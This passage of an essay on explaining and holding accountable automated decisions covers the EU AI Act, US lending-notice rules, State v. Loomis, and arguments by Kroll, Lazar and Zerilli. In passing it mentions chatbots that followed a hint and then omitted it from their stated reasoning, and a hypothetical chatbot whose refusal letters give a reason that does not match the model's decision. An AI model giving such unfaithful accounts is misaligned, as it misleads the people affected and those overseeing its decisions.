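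It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. According to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 postponed only certain sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the European Union's exemption for systems already in use by December 2027 covers Article 86 as well as the rules on data. Read literally, these provisions leave the right with almost nothing to apply to, although a court might interpret them differently. Critics cited in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warned that the delay could weaken the law.

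The forum for accountability was also incomplete when the amendments to the AI Act appeared. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that are to supervise certain AI systems. The Act lets people complain to such an authority, but Wendehorst and Dorffner find it unclear how far this counts as a remedy.

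### Lending notices in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for their decisions long before neural networks came into use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must disclose the specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender can't withhold the reasons because its model is too complex. The duty to give them comes from the Act and doesn't depend on that statement.

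However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also lets lenders choose the principal reasons in more than one way. They may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants.

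These methods can disagree. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and requires 70 in total:

| | Income | Debts | Length of residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 24 | 15 | 71 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 26 | 12 | 78 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 5 points for length of residence when compared with people who just passed, but 10 points for income when compared with all applicants. The lender could truthfully put either factor first. American law therefore requires something like a feature attribution, which also depends on the baseline. Lenders must accurately state which factors counted, but they don't have to tell applicants what change would have reversed the decision.

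### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how much a defendant may know about a secret program used in his sentencing. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report from the program, COMPAS, that rated him a high risk. The program's owner would not reveal how it calculated the ratings, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge their accuracy.

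The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could see his ratings and check the answers and criminal record behind them. But it barred judges from using such reports to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required the reports to carry warnings, including one that the calculation is secret.

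So the court accepted reasons in place of causes, but good reasons for a sentence can leave out something that affected it. A judge might give a defendant six years because the program rated him a high risk, when a low rating would have led to four. The judge can still write a sound justification for six years that relies only on the crime and the defendant's record. Nobody can repeat the judge's decision with a different report to find out that the rating added two years.

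The court left Loomis with about as much information as a loan applicant who knows what was on her form and what score she got. Under the GDPR judgment, the applicant would also be entitled to learn how the information on her form was connected to her score.

### Accountability without explanation

Some researchers think that explanation gets too much attention. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six co-authors argue that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It isn't sufficient because readers may not be able to tell what the code will do, or whether it is the code that really ran. With machine learning, the code for training doesn't even contain the rule that the model learned. It isn't necessary because cryptography offers another way to check a decision. For the loan, this could work as follows:

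1. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string that it computes from the model file and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing useful about the model, but the lender can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.
2. The lender runs the model on the applicant's form.
3. It sends her a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed model gives her form a score below 0.85. She can check the proof without seeing the model.

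The proof would show that the lender had applied the same model to everyone and had not made up a result for her. CK had no such assurance, since the score she received did not fit the refusal. But the applicant could have a valid proof and still not know that her postcode had affected the decision, or whether it should have. Kroll and co-authors call what the proof establishes procedural regularity, and distinguish it from fairness.

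Their argument about source code extends to explanations. A lender can explain a refusal accurately to someone who has no power over it, so explanation isn't sufficient for accountability. It isn't always necessary either. For example, the makers of face analysis programs improved them after an audit that did not establish what caused the programs' errors. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), treat explanation as one tool alongside statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. Explanation is most useful where nobody can specify in advance everything that would count as a mistake.

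Suppose an equality body sends a lender 500 pairs of forms that are identical except that one has a North postcode and the other a South postcode. In 120 pairs, the lender accepts the South form and refuses the North one. The body can demand a change without an explanation from the lender. Its evidence is causal because each pair is an intervention on one input. Accountability often requires somebody to find out what the model's output depends on, though it may not require the lender to explain itself.

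If a lender refuses members of an ethnic minority twice as often as everyone else, that association can be enough for EU law on indirect discrimination to require the lender to show that its practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An engineer's description of every step from postcode to score would not meet this requirement, because it would explain how the model produces the score without giving reasons for the practice.

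Liability rules can also reduce the need for an explanation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court may presume either point if it is likely to be true, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. This would help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but not the loan applicant, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data rather than purely financial harm.

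Good logs help with all these methods. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but this requirement has been postponed.

These alternatives, like certificates of accuracy, help an individual less, because testing 500 pairs of forms can't reveal a clerk's mistake on one real form.

### What the powerful owe to everyone else

Lazar argues that tests and good results are not enough to justify power over people. To have such power is to shape people's prospects, choices or beliefs without their being able to do the same in return. It has to be justified in three respects: what it is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. Wise decisions settle only the first, so even a wise and kindly dictator's power is not fully justified.

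People who authorise others to govern them must be able to find out whether those others are following the rules and have the authority they claim. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement. For example, if a town secretly picks 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record, a passer-by who is ordered to pick up litter cannot confirm that the constable has any authority. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give the constable any.

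On this view, institutions owe the explanation mainly to the political community rather than to the person affected. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to do so on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a tiny change in the input would have reversed the result. He doesn't ask for a detailed account of a network's inner workings. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. An explanation of its decisions showed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

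According to Lazar, accountability requires a causal account of what particular people contributed. For the loan, this means finding out who decided to include postcodes, who set the threshold at 0.85 and who approved the model despite the missing data on job security. Minutes, emails and version histories are better evidence of this than any experiment on the network.

The argument is strongest for governments and for platforms that set the rules of public debate. It is weaker for a single lender, because an applicant can try another one. A scoring company that serves every lender in a country has far more power, since one unexplained score could shut a person out of credit altogether. (The applicant may have a personal claim to an explanation in either case. Lazar regards Kate Vredenburgh's argument for an individual right as compatible with a duty to the public.)

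Alex London argues that accuracy should come before explanation. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages: trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. The lender could at least run a trial, by lending to randomly chosen low-scoring applicants and seeing how many repay. But its interests differ from the applicant's. If it earns more by refusing reliable borrowers in North than by paying to verify their jobs, refusing them will look like a success in a trial that measures profit.

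### The double standard

People can't fully explain what caused their own decisions either. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque algorithms often hold them to a higher standard than human decision-makers. People expect a judge or loan officer to explain a decision by giving reasons, not by describing what happened in the brain.

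Those reasons may not even be the real ones. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position. Chatbots did much the same in the experiments where they followed a hint and then left it out of their reasoning.

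Lazar answers that institutions can explain decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and who had the authority to decide. Lazar thinks organisations that use algorithms can meet the same demands with existing techniques.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks explanation is impossible for people and machines alike. It also suggests the double-standard argument is partly right, since none of the laws above requires a lender to account for individual nodes in its network, just as no one asks a loan officer to account for individual neurons.

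There is a good case for holding models to a higher standard than people where that standard is easy to meet. An engineer can rerun a lending model in seconds with only the applicant's postcode changed, a test that nobody can run on a loan officer's past decision. The lender can hardly complain that it is unfair to ask for the result just because human officers could not supply it. A flaw in the model also affects everyone who applies, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only the people that officer sees, and a colleague may not share it.

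### Three ways of asking about one refusal

Explanation, data governance and accountability are easy to confuse because they often use the same documents. They differ in what they are trying to find out and in what can happen afterwards:

| | Explanation | Data governance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What would have changed her score? | Were the data lawful, accurate and suitable? | Was the lender right to refuse her in this way, and what should happen if not? |
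| Thing examined | The model and her form | The records of past borrowers and how staff handled them | The conduct of the lender and its staff |
| Evidence | Runs of the model with different inputs | Contracts, datasheets and samples of the records | Policies, logs, audits and testimony |
| Who answers | An engineer with access to the model | The staff responsible for the data | The lender's managers, to a regulator or court |
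| Remedy | She can correct her form or knows what to contest | The lender corrects, removes or replaces data | A new decision, compensation, a fine or a ban on using the model |
| Typical failure | A plausible account that doesn't match the model | Good records of data that produced an unfair model | Nobody has the power to demand an answer |

Explanation, data governance and accountability are separate, and any one of them can succeed while the other two fail. Suppose the lender refits its model every month, overwrites the old version and deletes the old records without noting where they came from. By the time the applicant complains, no one can run the model that refused her or examine the data behind it, so explanation and data governance have both failed. But suppose the regulator can order a new decision when a lender can't justify the old one. It orders one, and a loan officer reads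 the applicant's employment contract, sees that her job is secure and grants the loan. The regulator also fines the lender for failing to keep records. The lender has then been held accountable, even though no one can find out why the model gave the applicant 0.80.

Another lender might have a web page where a refused applicant can change any entry on her form and see the new score. She enters a South postcode and gets 0.90, which correctly explains the refusal. But the lender bought many of its records from a broker that had no right to sell them. It also operates from a country whose regulator never replies to complaints, so she can do nothing about the refusal even though she knows exactly what caused it.

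A third lender handles its data properly. Past borrowers agreed to the use of their records, auditors have checked samples, and the datasheet lists everything that is missing. But a chatbot with no access to the scoring model writes the refusal letters, and it usually gives the applicant's income as the reason. No employee has the authority to change a decision, and no outside body can review one. The applicant asks for and gets a raise, but when she applies again, the lender refuses her because she still lives in North.
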